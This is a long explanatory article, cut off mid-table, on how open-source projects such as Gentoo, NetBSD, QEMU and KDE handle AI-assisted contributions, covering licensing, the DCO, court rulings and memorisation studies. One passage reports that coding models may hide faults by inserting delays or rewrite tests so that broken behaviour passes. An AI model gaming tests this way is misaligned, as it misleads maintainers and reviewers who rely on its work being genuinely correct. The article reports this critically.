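# AI-Assisted Code in Open-Source Projects: Disputes over Consent, Quality and Security Software

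## How open-source projects accept code, and what coding assistants changed

Open-source software is published with its source code, the text that programmers write, under a licence that lets anyone read, use, change and share the program. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers and every Android phone, is a well-known example. Many open-source projects accept changes from strangers. Since 2024 they have argued over whether to keep doing so when a significant part of the change was written by a coding assistant, a tool such as GitHub Copilot or Claude Code that is built on a large language model. Some projects forbid such contributions, others accept them on conditions, and many have no rule.

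### From a stranger's computer to a release

Suppose a user finds that a file-copying program crashes on file names with accented letters. She downloads the source code from the project's repository, the shared store of the official code and its history, which is usually on the website GitHub. She fixes the faulty lines on her own computer, checks that the program no longer crashes, and saves the change as a commit, a record that includes a short note on what the change does.

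She cannot write to the official copy, because only the project's maintainers have the right to accept changes into it. Anyone else who offers code, documentation or a bug report is a contributor. So she opens a pull request, a proposed change that GitHub compares line by line with the old version, letting others examine it before a maintainer accepts it.

Opening the pull request usually sets off automated checks. A server builds the program with her change and runs the project's tests, small programs that feed in a known input and compare the result with the expected one. The tests exist largely to catch regressions, things that worked in an earlier release but fail in a later one. A pass means the change broke nothing the tests cover. A few projects now add an AI reviewer at this stage. Kubernetes' *Open source maintainership in the age of AI* describes one trial, in which contributors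 get a quick first reading without waiting for a maintainer.

A person then has to review the change. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts Kubernetes and many other projects, says reviewers must read and understand every pull request, judge whether it is correct and secure, and consider whether the project can maintain it for years. Often a second reviewer does the same. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) notes that reviewers also weigh how well the change fits the project's design and what they know of the contributor. The reviewer may ask for corrections, sometimes over several rounds. The procedure varies between projects, and the password manager KeePassXC has its own version.

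If the maintainer is satisfied, he merges the change into the official code. Every few weeks or months, the maintainers publish the merged changes as a numbered release, which often reaches users through a distribution such as Debian that packages thousands of programs. The contributor may never come back, and if the code breaks two years later, the maintainers have to work out what it was meant to do.

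Many maintainers do this work unpaid. In a survey of more than 400 maintainers by the software company Tidelift, 60% were unpaid, though the share was 47% when respondents could select several sources of income (*60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work*, 2024). According to the Open Source Initiative's *Maintainer Month 2026* (2026), small teams or individuals look after many of the projects on which infrastructure depends. In Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real*, 44% of maintainers cited burnout as a reason they had quit or considered quitting.

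Reviewers are scarce because they must already know the code, and a project may have only two or three people who do. Even a good fix takes up their time. *Respectful Open Source* (2026) describes a developer who had a fix ready but decided not to send it after seeing the maintainer's backlog. Meanwhile, the number of possible contributors keeps growing. About 36 million developers joined GitHub in 2025, and GitHub acknowledges in *What to expect for open source in 2026* (2026) that review time has in many cases risen faster than the number of maintainers.

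Before coding assistants, writing a patch for an unfamiliar program took an evening or a week, so whoever sent one usually understood at least the part they changed. The time required acted as an unplanned filter on contributions.

### Who owns a contribution

Copyright in code belongs to whoever wrote it, or to their employer, from the moment it is written. Nobody else may copy or alter it without permission. An open-source licence gives everyone that permission in advance.

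Permissive licences, such as the MIT licence, require little more than keeping the author's notice in place. Under the GNU General Public License (GPL), the best-known copyleft licence, anyone who distributes a program derived from the licensed code must release that program under the same licence. Pasting GPL code into a program with different terms can therefore breach the licence, so projects care about provenance, meaning where code came from and under what licence.

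In most projects, contributors keep their copyright and license their work to the project on the same terms the project offers everyone. Some projects, including Kubernetes, require each contributor to accept a separate licensing agreement. Others rely on the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a short text. The Linux kernel's developers wrote it after the company SCO Group alleged, in litigation in the early 2000s, that the kernel contained SCO's code without permission.

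The Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO)* reproduces the wording. A contributor who signs certifies one of three things, without having to say which:

- that the contribution "was created in whole or in part by me" and that the contributor has the right to submit it under the licence indicated in the file;
- that it builds on earlier work which, to the best of the contributor's knowledge, carries a suitable open-source licence, and that this licence allows the contributor to submit the modified version;
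- that another person who made the same certification passed it on, and that the contributor has not modified it.

Every signer also agrees that the record of the contribution, including personal details, is public and that the project may keep it indefinitely. To sign, a contributor adds a "Signed-off-by" line to the commit with a name and email address. The DCO is a one-way statement, not a contract or a licence, and it is useful because it puts a named person behind each change. The current text dates from 2006, when it was simpler to certify that code was "created by me", and the kernel's developers have since had to decide who signs for code that a model wrote.

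### How a coding assistant produces code

Companies that build large language models collect enormous quantities of text as training data, including source code from public repositories, much of it open source. In training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a passage, and an algorithm compares each prediction with the real text and adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the model can continue a half-written function as a programmer might. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and produce code that runs.

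After training, only the model's numerical parameters remain. The model does not look up files when it generates code, and its output carries no record of which programs shaped it. That output is mostly a new arrangement, but models occasionally reproduce a passage of their training data almost word for word, without the original licence notice.

Programmers use these models in roughly three ways. With line completion, the assistant suggests the rest of a line or function as the programmer types, and the programmer accepts it with a keystroke. In a chat, the programmer describes a problem and copies out the answer. An agent gets a task and uses tools to read and edit the project's files, run the tests, read the error messages and try again until the tests pass. It can also open a pull request before anyone has looked at the result. CNCF (2026) surveyed 133 contributors to cloud software and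 found that nearly half used an assistant inside their editor or command line, while only about a tenth still copied code out of a chatbot.

Programmers who submit AI-assisted code vary widely in how well they understand it, though their pull requests may look alike. Some read, test and rewrite every line the assistant produces, while others accept the code without reading or understanding it, a practice called vibe coding.

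By 2026 coding assistants had become ordinary. In JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July, 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. JetBrains sells such tools, though it weighted the sample to reduce the bias towards its own customers. Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026) gives a figure of 83% for the use of any AI tool at work, taken from the annual survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) cautions that Stack Overflow's respondents chose to take part and so may not represent developers as a whole. Both surveys asked about jobs, and volunteers on open-source projects may behave differently. Still, a project that bans coding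 assistants is now asking most professional programmers to work without tools they use in their jobs.

### Rights, correctness and reviewers' time

The three recurring objections to AI-assisted contributions are close to the main concerns CNCF heard when it asked its contributors what worried them: security vulnerabilities, licence compliance and the burden on reviewers. These contributors mostly accepted the tools.

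The objection about rights has a legal part and a moral part, which people often conflate. The legal worry is that a model may reproduce somebody's copyleft code without its licence, and that the project will then distribute it unlawfully. A contributor who signs the DCO in good faith cannot rule this out, because the assistant gives no provenance for its code. The moral complaint, or consent objection, is that companies trained models on programmers' work without asking them, and that this was wrong whether or not a court would allow it. Checking the output for copied passages may ease the legal worry but doesn't address the consent objection, because the alleged wrong happened when the model was trained.

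A model learns to produce code that resembles working code, so faulty code can look very much like correct code. In *AI Slop and the Software Commons*, Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) note that a model may hide a timing fault by inserting a delay, or rewrite a test so that it accepts the broken behaviour. They add that tests generated by a model can share the mistaken assumptions of the code under test, so passing them proves very little. They recommend also running each new test on the old code, where it should fail. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48% of respondents trusted AI output when they could easily verify it, and under 7% trusted it for important decisions.

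Maintainers who use assistants reply that people write bugs too, and that projects have review and testing for that reason. I see no easy general answer, because it depends on whether reviewers can keep up.

The third objection concerns reviewers' time, which Baltes and colleagues compare to a common pasture. A contributor gains from each extra pull request, but someone else has to check it. As long as a human must approve each one, total review time grows with the number submitted. One team in their material had six reviewers and received 30 pull requests a day. According to CNCF, a maintainer of Kyverno, a tool for enforcing rules on computer clusters, saw 20 arrive in 15 minutes.

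Developers call the worst of this material AI slop: low-quality output that people submit in volume and that takes more effort to review than to produce. Raskin and colleagues searched 10,000 popular GitHub repositories for pull requests that maintainers had marked with that word or a similar one. They found 1,786, nearly all from the year before July 2026, with a peak of 342 in May. Only 76 repositories had any, and two of those accounted for over 40% of the total. This is surely an undercount, since the search misses bad pull requests that maintainers closed without labelling, but it suggests that slop is spread very unevenly across projects. Most of the pull requests were small, with a median of 37 changed lines. Submitters disclosed that they had used an AI tool in only 14% of cases.

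Before coding assistants, a maintainer who patiently corrected a beginner's code might gain a colleague as well as the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises work by Robles and German, who found that projects write AI policies partly to protect this way for newcomers to learn. If the beginner pastes each comment into a chatbot and returns the answer, the maintainer is no longer teaching them.

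### Secrets and untrusted input

A bad merge in a game or a drawing program usually causes a crash, which users notice and report, and the project then fixes it. Security faults often go unnoticed until an attacker finds them, because they don't interfere with normal use.

A password manager keeps all of a person's passwords in one encrypted file. A code change could make the random numbers used in the encryption predictable while the file still saves and opens, the tests still pass, and users have nothing to report. Someone who steals the file might then be able to read it. A later release could fix the program, but it couldn't protect passwords that had already been stolen.

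Programs that handle data from untrusted sources have a related problem. The kernel receives such data from network traffic, curl from web servers, and rsync, which copies files between machines, from the computer at the other end. Suppose an incoming message states its own length and the program copies that many bytes into memory without checking. This works when the stated length is correct, but an attacker can send a false one, overwrite part of the program's memory and may end up in control of the machine. C, the main language of the kernel, curl and rsync, does not check for this automatically. According to JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), developers who work mainly in C and C++ wrote 38% of their code entirely by hand, compared with an average of about 27%.

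Attackers look for inputs that nobody thought to test. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), cited in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026), showed that AI-generated code can pass its functional tests and still contain security flaws. The same is true of human code, so reviewers have to decide how much evidence to demand. Baltes and colleagues would demand more as the risk rises, so that a short description may be enough for a correction to the documentation, while a change to authentication code, which controls who gets in, needs tests and a detailed explanation. In security software, few people are able to review that explanation. Pay also seems to matter, since Tidelift found that paid maintainers were 55% more likely than unpaid ones to follow important security and maintenance practices.

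## Gentoo, NetBSD and QEMU: the early bans

Gentoo is a Linux distribution whose users mostly compile their own programs, using build recipes that Gentoo's volunteers write. In April 2024 it became the first distribution to ban AI-assisted contributions. NetBSD, an operating system descended from Unix, adopted a narrower rule a month later. QEMU is a program that runs many virtual machines, which are simulated computers inside a real one. Its developers argued for more than a year and a half before they banned AI-generated content in June 2025, and they relaxed the ban in December 2026.

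### Gentoo's motion

In February 2024, Michał Górny, a member of the council that governs Gentoo, wrote to the developers' mailing list to propose the ban. The council voted on 14 April. All six members present voted yes and the seventh was absent, according to the meeting summary (Gentoo, 2024).

The motion forbids anyone to contribute content "created with the assistance of Natural Language Processing artificial intelligence tools". It therefore covers documentation as well as code, and a contributor who thoroughly rewrites a model's draft still breaks it. One council member added for the record that it applied to ChatGPT, Copilot and similar models but did not rule out more specialised machine learning. Górny meant it only for Gentoo's own work, because the project does not control how other people write the thousands of programs it packages.

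The stated concerns were copied code that could breach copyright, faulty submissions, and ethics. The ethical complaints included the use of copyrighted work to train commercial models, the energy and water that data centres consume, lost jobs, worse customer service, and the help that models give to spammers. KDE's contributors later made the use of copyrighted work for training the centre of their own dispute.

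The council can revisit the motion if somebody makes the case for a tool that raises none of these concerns. A small model that runs on the contributor's own computer and was trained only on suitably licensed code might avoid the copyright and ethical concerns, but the leading commercial assistants plainly would not. Several members said they did not intend the rule to be permanent, at least in that form. Two days after the vote, Górny announced the decision in *AI policy approved* (2024) and began drafting a page to explain it.

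In a later post on Gentoo's mailing list, one writer welcomed the ban but criticised its wording. They wanted it to cover all automatically generated content, arguing that any of it could flood the project with low-quality material, and asked for a list of acceptable uses.

Outsiders objected to the principle of the ban in reader comments on *Gentoo bans AI-created contributions* (2024), an article on the Linux news site LWN. One argued that a person who guides the model and takes responsibility for the result has made the contribution, however they produced it. The same reader conceded that the case would be different if a model could submit a change by itself, perhaps without anyone reading it, but thought that was some way off. Agents can do this now, so the argument covers fewer contributions than it did in 2024. Other readers thought a ban would fail and preferred rules on how to use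 the tools. One planned to keep using them for routine code but did not contribute to Gentoo. These comments are weak evidence of whether Gentoo lost any help because of the ban.

### NetBSD's presumption

NetBSD's developers added their rule to an existing section of the commit guidelines, the instructions for people who can change the official code. That section already prohibited committing "tainted" code. Anyone committing code they had not written had to check that its licence allowed NetBSD to import and distribute it, and ask its authors whether they had written all of it themselves.

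The addition to NetBSD's guidelines appears in *Adds the current policy on LLM generated code to the website* (2024), a 15 May reply to a request to publish the policy. Committers must presume that code from "a large language model or similar technology", such as Copilot, ChatGPT or Code Llama, is tainted. Nobody may commit such code "without prior written approval by core", the small group that leads the project.

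The reasoning is clear from where the rule appears in the guidelines. A committer can ask a human author where code came from, but cannot get a reliable answer from a model. According to Hackaday's *NetBSD bans AI generated code from commits* (2024), the rule is meant to keep out code under an incompatible or proprietary licence. Copied GPL code would be a bigger problem for NetBSD than for a GPL project, because NetBSD's permissive terms let companies use the system in closed products, and the GPL would conflict with that permission.

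Tom's Hardware's *Linux distros ban 'tainted' AI-generated code* interpreted the approval clause as a way to make sure that AI-written features work, and wrongly counted NetBSD as a Linux distribution. The clause appears among questions about licences, and the new text gives no quality or ethical reason. The text also doesn't mention documentation or bug reports, or specify what evidence would persuade the core group to approve something.

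### QEMU and the certificate of origin

QEMU takes proposed changes as patches on a public mailing list, so most of its developers' argument over AI is on record. Daniel Berrangé began it in November 2023 with a first proposal in which he described himself as "anti-risk" and said he had nothing against AI tools as such. He argued that because everyone knew the tools existed, the project was in effect accepting their output by staying silent. He thought the law on licensing that output was unsettled, and he distrusted reassurance from companies that sold the tools.

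Most replies were favourable, yet Berrangé let the proposal lapse. When Markus Armbruster, another developer, asked why, Berrangé answered that the text might go too far in its interpretation of the DCO, according to Armbruster's cover letter on QEMU's list. Armbruster thought the text basically sound and revived it, because it is easier to relax a rule than to tighten one. In a June discussion (QEMU, 2025), a reviewer pointed out that documentation raised the same concerns as code, and the next versions referred to "content" instead.

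Under QEMU's finished policy, set out in *Code provenance*, maintainers declined any contribution they knew or suspected included AI output. The policy named Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude and Code Llama, and any agents built on them. Contributors could still use AI to research algorithms, analyse code or find bugs, as long as none of the output ended up in the patch.

The main argument concerned the Developer's Certificate of Origin, which every QEMU contributor must sign. Suppose a contributor wants to certify a function written by an AI assistant. She could state that it builds on earlier work under a suitable licence, but she does not know which earlier work shaped it, and the training data probably included code under many licences, some incompatible with QEMU's. She could state that another person certified the code and passed it to her, but the code came from a model, which cannot certify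 it. In the message accompanying the change to QEMU's documentation, the developers concluded that nobody could credibly make either statement while the licensing of AI output remained in dispute.

They did not discuss the DCO's remaining option, which covers work the contributor created "in whole or in part" and has the right to submit. A programmer who designs a function, has an assistant fill it in and then edits the result has created part of it. She still needs the right to submit the rest, and whether she has it is in dispute. When a contributor builds on earlier work, though, she certifies its license only to the best of her knowledge, and programmers have always signed the DCO without proving that nothing in a patch came from a half-remembered GPL program. But they usually know when they are copying, and a person using an assistant may not.

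Berrangé's doubt was therefore fair. Signing for AI output carries a risk, but a contributor who honestly believes the output is original is at worst mistaken. The DCO comes from the Linux kernel project, which lets people sign for AI-assisted code.

QEMU's policy also exempted contributors who could show that the licence and copyright status of a tool's output was clear. In September 2025, Paolo Bonzini proposed a change to *docs/code-provenance*, calling this exemption infeasible because nobody agreed on how to show that the status was clear. The developers then let contributors seek an exception by explaining what they wanted to use AI for and persuading the project that they could credibly sign the DCO in that case. Bonzini acknowledged that such exceptions would not "solve the AI copyright problem". Another patch to the document would have exempted mechanical edits, on the ground that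 they contain little creative work. By May 2026 the list of exceptions was still empty.

In July 2025, Hrdina (2025) proposed the strict version for libvirt, a library for managing virtual machines, changing only the project's name and a link.

### From a ban to conditions

In May 2026, Michael Tsirkin, another QEMU developer, proposed exceptions and labels, describing them in *code-provenance* (Tsirkin, 2026) as a first step that did not go far enough. A few days later, Bonzini (2026), in *docs/devel*, proposed rewriting the policy, borrowing much of the explanation from another developer, Kevin Wolf.

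Bonzini wrote that a complete ban had been easy to maintain while models rarely produced usable code. Projects that accepted AI-assisted work had not run into serious legal trouble, and the software company Red Hat had judged the risk acceptable, though a community of individuals does not have a company's lawyers. The proposal allowed AI where a copyright problem would be easy to undo: mechanical edits, tests, documentation, and bug fixes of up to 20 lines. Contributors could not use it for core code that other parts depend on unless a maintainer agreed beforehand. They would add an "AI-used-for" line stating whether the model had helped with code, tests, documentation or research.

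Peter Maydell accepted most of this but found an inconsistency. Individual maintainers can sensibly waive the limits if the purpose is to protect reviewers' time, but not if it is to keep tainted code easy to remove, because one maintainer's waiver then puts the whole project at risk. Tsirkin replied that a maintainer could tell when code was so specific to QEMU that accidental copying was out of the question. That may be true of QEMU's internal infrastructure, but it is harder to judge for code that emulates standard hardware, which many other programs also support.

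Maydell was also uneasy about AI-written documentation, which no compiler or test can check. He argued that documentation should record what the developers intended, and that a model writing it from the code can only describe what the code does. Bonzini agreed. Tsirkin valued AI's help for people who write English as a second language, and Maydell did not object to AI correcting or translating text that a person had written.

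QEMU's old ban stayed in place for months and was still in the project's documentation in October 2026, according to Open Source Says No, a website that tracks such bans. On 7 December, the Russian-language news site OpenNET reported in *Проект QEMU разрешил ограниченный приём изменений, созданных при помощи AI* (2026) that QEMU now accepts AI-generated code if contributors label it and take responsibility for it. The developers do not yet agree on large changes and have put off a decision on them.

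The new rules also allow only people to write to maintainers, file reports, submit changes or comment on them. People may use AI to correct their grammar, and may quote the results of automated bug-finding tools.

It is unclear whether Gentoo or NetBSD has changed its rule since 2024. NetBSD's wording has spread to Veloren, an open-source game. In October 2026, Open Source Says No recorded almost the same sentence in the game's contribution rules, but without NetBSD's option of prior approval.

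### If the courts settled the copyright question

If a court ruled that a model's output is not, in general, derived from its training data, NetBSD's presumption would lose most of its basis, and so would QEMU's original argument about the DCO. A smaller risk would remain, because a model could still reproduce a GPL function almost word for word and put the project in breach of the licence without the contributor noticing.

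A ruling that nobody owns machine-written code would be awkward for copyleft projects. Contributors could submit such code freely, but a company could also copy it from QEMU into a closed product, since the GPL binds people only through copyright. In May 2026, Bonzini thought the law was converging on the view that nobody owns such code.

Gentoo's other concerns, about quality and ethics, do not depend on the courts. The quality concern has weakened since 2024 as the tools have improved. QEMU's developers said they changed their policy partly because of this improvement. AI can now propose a finished fix while reviewing a patch, or write a test that confirms a suspected bug. The ethical concerns are more durable, since the objection about consent never depended on what a court would allow.

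QEMU's developers changed their estimate of the legal risk without waiting for a ruling. By then they had another reason to limit AI-assisted code, one that did not depend on copyright law. Bonzini argued that AI makes a patch easier to write, but a reviewer can no longer assume that the submitter has thought through every line.

### Enforcing a ban

Maintainers cannot reliably recognise AI-written code, and doing so is getting harder. QEMU has had a similar problem in its bug tracker, where it never banned AI. Bennée (2026) writes in *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age* that low-quality AI reports have become more plausible and harder to identify. One account filed 120 seemingly valid reports within a few minutes. The speed revealed that account's use of AI, but maintainers would have no such clue with a single careful patch.

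Maintainers who reject every patch they suspect is AI-generated will sometimes turn away a person who simply writes stiff, over-explained code. Rejecting only the patches whose contributors admit to using AI penalizes those contributors for being honest, and disclosure was already rare among the pull requests that Raskin and colleagues collected.

How much undetected AI code matters depends on the purpose of the ban. If the ban is meant to protect quality and reviewers' time, the AI code that escapes notice is mostly good enough to pass for a competent person's work, and maintainers can still use the ban to refuse the rest quickly. The ban is much weaker at keeping out copied code, because copied code is a legal problem however well it works, and a skilled contributor's polished patch is the hardest to catch.

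Nobody checks DCO signatures either, though. They work because most people will not sign a false statement, and because the project can point to the signature later. A ban can work the same way. If copied code turns up, the project will still have to remove it, but it can show that it tried to keep such code out. Petridis (2026), a GNOME developer, goes further in *The GNOME LLM Policy That I Want*. He thinks the purpose of these policies is to shape social norms, and that other projects have missed this.

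A project's social norms do not govern the outside code it depends on. Libreboot, a free replacement for the firmware that starts a computer, banned all AI-assisted code with its release 26.11 and dropped the ban in November 2026. Linuxiac's *Libreboot Reverses AI Code Ban, Adopts Reduction Policy* (2026) explains that Libreboot builds on another project, coreboot, whose developers accept AI-assisted code, so Libreboot was already distributing such code. Removing it all might have meant maintaining large forks.

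The founder now aims to reduce AI code where practical. The project dropped one feature after an AI-generated fix to it, so some users must set their laptops' battery charging limits by hand. It still recommends ReBIOS, a component written with extensive AI help, because the alternatives are proprietary. Gentoo avoided this difficulty by limiting its ban to its own work, so its users still run AI-assisted code from other projects, including the Linux kernel.

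## KDE: contributors object to how the models were trained

KDE is a community, largely of volunteers, that makes the Linux desktop Plasma and many applications, including the text editor Kate and the painting program Krita. KDE e.V., a registered German association, handles its money and legal affairs. In May 2025, a complaint about spam at KDE started an argument whose main subject became the lack of consent to AI training, one of the ethical objections Gentoo had listed.

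### The rule from GNOME's image viewer

Akseli Lahtinen (2025), in *Disallow or discourage use of "AI" tools*, told the kde-devel mailing list that AI slop was turning up in KDE's bug reports and forums, and that people were losing time working out whether long, nonsensical reports were serious. Lahtinen did not mind what anyone used in their own projects but wanted an official notice for KDE's shared spaces. As a model, Lahtinen linked to a rule just adopted by Loupe, the image viewer of GNOME, the other large Linux desktop project.

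Sophie, the Loupe developer who wrote the rule, announced it in *Loupe no longer allows generative AI contributions* (2025). The rule bans anything generated by a large language model or chatbot, including code, documentation, bug reports and artwork. Contributors may use a model to translate their reports and comments into English, and to look things up, though the project would rather they read the documentation or asked a person. The stated reasons are poor quality and "likely copyright violations", and the rule is presented as a precaution.

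Sophie had other reasons for the rule but left them out of its text. In the announcement, Sophie objects that companies profit from open-source code and artists' work "without permission or compensation", and that reliance on AI will entrench the oppression of marginalised people. The text that KDE's contributors were invited to copy therefore doesn't include the objection about consent.

One person who replied worried that beginners, many of whom now learn with AI, would contribute elsewhere. Another thought an inexperienced programmer could not pass off a model's code as their own, because they would have to explain its technical decisions to a maintainer. That was a fair point in early 2025, but it is weaker now that a chatbot can also supply the explanation.

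Many GNOME projects have adopted the wording of Loupe's rule, according to *Please Do Not Ban AI-Assisted Issue Reports* (2026), which asks them to drop the part about bug reports. That part has since affected security reporting. GNOME's security team decided in July 2026 to stop forwarding vulnerability reports to projects that ban AI-generated content, because most reports now contain some, according to a summary quoted by Rainbolt (2026) in *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking*. GNOME as a whole has no rule. Somebody proposed one in late 2026 and later retracted it, and Day (2026) describes a fair amount of fallout in *On the AI RFC*.

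### The mailing-list thread

Justin Zobel replied to Lahtinen the next day that most AI tools scrape code, "read: steal", with no attribution. He considered generated code a legal risk unless somebody could verify its source, and guessed that 99.999% of the people using the tools could not. A few days later he called it "literally gambling", because KDE e.V. may end up in court if a contributor can't name the licences of the code behind the output.

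Felix Ernst said he would accept AI if all the training data carried a licence that allows this use, and he named two, CC0 and the WTFPL. With CC0, authors give up their copyright as far as the law lets them, while the WTFPL lets anyone do anything with the work. He reasoned that the copyright holders would then have given some sort of consent. Ernst would also have liked to advertise Plasma as "free of AI", even if that was not entirely true.

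Konstantin Kharlamov thought such a slogan would do harm by pressuring maintainers to remove AI features from KDE's own programs, such as the completion plugins in Kate. In his experience, most people who call themselves anti-AI object to unlicensed AI and would accept a model whose makers had the right to use its training data.

Benson Muite agreed that code from a model trained on unknown data was a problem, and pointed out that KDE produces a lot of data itself, which AI tools might be able to use ethically. KDE's code might be enough to adapt an existing coding model to KDE's conventions, but that model would already have been trained on other data, and KDE has far too little code to train a capable model from scratch. KDE's contributors also chose their licences without this use in mind, so a strict reading of consent would mean asking them too.

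People already using the tools objected to a ban. Ilya Bizyaev had used AI models, with careful manual review, to modernise KDE's Russian website. He said the team could not have done that much work otherwise, and that he would not spend ten times as long on it if KDE banned the tools. Jin Liu noted that Chinese input software has predicted the next word with language models for three decades, so in a broad enough sense every Chinese sentence he types is "by AI". He saw no consensus among the developers and wanted a plain answer on whether a ban was coming.

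Jakob Petsovits asked people to stop arguing about "AI". He wrote that licensing, quality, wasted time and computing power were separate concerns, and that KDE should first try to ban the particular thing it disliked. His advice also applies to the word "steal", which people in the thread used in three senses. Some meant that companies broke the law when they trained their models, some that a model may give a contributor somebody's licensed code, and others that using people's work without asking is wrong, whether or not it is legal. A person can hold any of these views without the other two, and different evidence bears on each.

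### Whether the training broke the law

Albert Vaca Cintora expected training to count as fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's permission. He wrote that if it did not count already, it soon would, because AI's benefits to society were too large for KDE to put up such a roadblock for itself. Christoph Cullmann replied that this would end copyright protection, which was what companies hoping to get rich from AI wanted.

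American judges deciding fair use weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original. The case against the AI companies is that they copied whole works for profit to build products that can compete with those works. The companies' best answer is that nobody reads the copies, because the training program uses them only to adjust a model, which then writes something else.

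Three American trial courts ruled in 2025 on whether training AI on copyrighted work without permission was fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup held in June that training on books was fair use and called it "exceedingly transformative". He did not extend this to the library Anthropic had built from pirated copies, and the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle that part of the case. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria found for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, mainly because the plaintiffs had brought too little evidence. He thought that training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances, since a model can flood the market with works that compete with the ones it learned from. In February, Stephanos Bibas had rejected a fair use defence in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, where a start-up had copied a legal publisher's case summaries to build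 a rival search tool, which was not a generative model.

None of these cases was about source code. Chhabria's reasoning about markets may help programmers less than novelists, because few people sell their open-source code, although some companies sell commercial licences to programs that are also available under the GPL. The rulings do not go as far as Cullmann fears. The plaintiffs in Alsup's case did not complain that the model reproduced their books for its users, and his decision does not permit anyone to distribute copied passages.

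The best-known case about a coding assistant is *Doe v. GitHub*, which anonymous programmers brought against GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in November 2022. They alleged that Copilot outputs their code without the copyright notices, which US law forbids removing, and that the companies broke the terms of open-source licences. They did not claim that the training itself infringed copyright. In 2024 Judge Jon Tigar dismissed the claim about notices because the programmers had not shown Copilot producing identical copies of their code. He let the licence claim go ahead, then paused the case so that the Ninth Circuit appeals court could decide whether the law on notices requires an identical copy. A win for the programmers on that point would matter a great deal to anyone who distributes Copilot's output, but it would not settle KDE's question of whether the training was lawful.

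KDE e.V. is based in Germany, which has no fair use, as Ingo Klöcker pointed out in the thread. A 2019 European Union directive has a more specific exception that lets anyone copy works they have lawful access to, including software, to mine them for patterns, unless the owner has reserved that right. Owners of material published online must make the reservation in machine-readable form. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these reservations.

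This opt-out is awkward for open-source programmers. The GPL and the MIT licence contain no reservation against mining because they were written before the question arose. The usual way to tell automated collectors to stay away is a file on the website, and a programmer whose project is on GitHub doesn't control GitHub's website. Anybody may also publish a copy of the program elsewhere without the reservation. An opt-out made today doesn't affect a model that was trained on the code in 2023.

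The directive may not cover everything a model retains, either. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in favour of GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of well-known songs almost exactly, so the court held that the model contained copies of them and that the exception for mining did not cover those copies. This was a first-instance ruling about songs, but the same reasoning would apply to a model that can reproduce a GPL-licensed function. The legal question about training therefore depends in part on how much models memorise.

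Vaca Cintora's forecast has held up fairly well in the United States, at least in trial court rulings about books. But his argument from the benefits to society is an argument for changing the law, and KDE has to work within existing law.

### Whether the output contains copied code

Zobel's worry about lawsuits concerns model output, because KDE never trained a model but does distribute whatever its contributors submit. Klöcker doubted that the danger was serious. He had learned programming mostly by reading other people's code and reusing its patterns, and nobody called that a violation. He thought a model would cause trouble only if it repeated code literally, and he asked how realistic that was. Zobel answered that Klöcker had studied and understood the code before writing his own, which is different from pasting.

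The two sides disagreed less than it seemed, since both treated literal copying as the problem. Neither had a figure for how often it happens.

The first message in a thread on KDE's forum the following spring, *(Sorry to bring up a contentious topic) KDE & AI/LLM policy* (2026), put the plagiarism rate of language models at 2–5% "even when not baited" and mentioned another source that seemed to give 10%. For the lower range, it linked to *Do Language Models Plagiarize?* (2023), by Jooyoung Lee and colleagues, who compared prose generated by GPT-2, a 2019 model, with the web pages it had learned from. They counted paraphrases and borrowed ideas as plagiarism along with exact copies, but copyright does not protect ideas.

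The 10% figure is from an article in *The Atlantic* about memorisation, which deals mostly with books. It probably goes back to work by Michael Aerni and colleagues (2024), who gave chatbots ordinary writing tasks such as letters and tutorials. For some kinds of task, up to 15% of the resulting text consisted of snippets of at least 50 characters that also appeared on the internet. Text that people wrote for the same tasks overlapped with the internet far less, which shows that the chatbots' overlap is more than stock phrases. But this study also looked at prose rather than code.

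The remaining study the poster cited, by Adrian de Wynter and colleagues (2023), is also about prose. They found that the outputs with the most memorised text were also more likely to score well for quality. The poster took this to suggest that a model's performance is directly tied to plagiarism. A correlation can't establish that, and well-known facts and set phrases may well raise both memorisation and quality scores.

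A similar figure also appeared on Krita's forum, where *Policy on LLM code?* argued for a ban.

Results for code may differ from those for prose, and researchers have measured code separately. In 2021, when Copilot was new, Albert Ziegler of GitHub searched about 450,000 suggestions made to GitHub's own employees for long passages that matched the training data. After he discarded the trivial matches, 41 remained, or about one in 11,000 suggestions. Each of the 41 passages appeared in at least ten different files, and most appeared in more than a hundred, so Copilot was mainly repeating code that programmers had already copied from one another many times. Ziegler worked for the company that sold Copilot. Even at the rate he found, a user who accepts dozens of suggestions a day would come across such a passage now and then.

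In 2024, Weiwei Xu and colleagues published a stricter test, LiCoEval. They gave 14 models the opening of functions from real open-source projects, had the models write the rest, and looked for results too similar to existing code to have plausibly been written independently. The better models produced such code in 0.88% to 2.01% of their answers. Most of the models also failed to give the right licence when asked, especially for copyleft code.

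Copying is far more common when someone tries to provoke it. Ali Al-Kaswan and colleagues (2024) selected passages that a code model seemed likely to have memorised, gave it the beginnings, and recovered 47% of them. Larger models memorised more. These results bear on whether a model contains copies, which was an issue for the Munich court, but much less on whether a contributor who asks for a new settings dialog in Plasma would receive copied code.

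| Study | Material | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, 2023 | prose from GPT-2 | exact copies, paraphrases and borrowed ideas | 2–5%, as the KDE poster quotes it |
| Aerni and colleagues, 2024 | prose from chatbots | snippets of 50 characters or more found online | up to 15% of the text |
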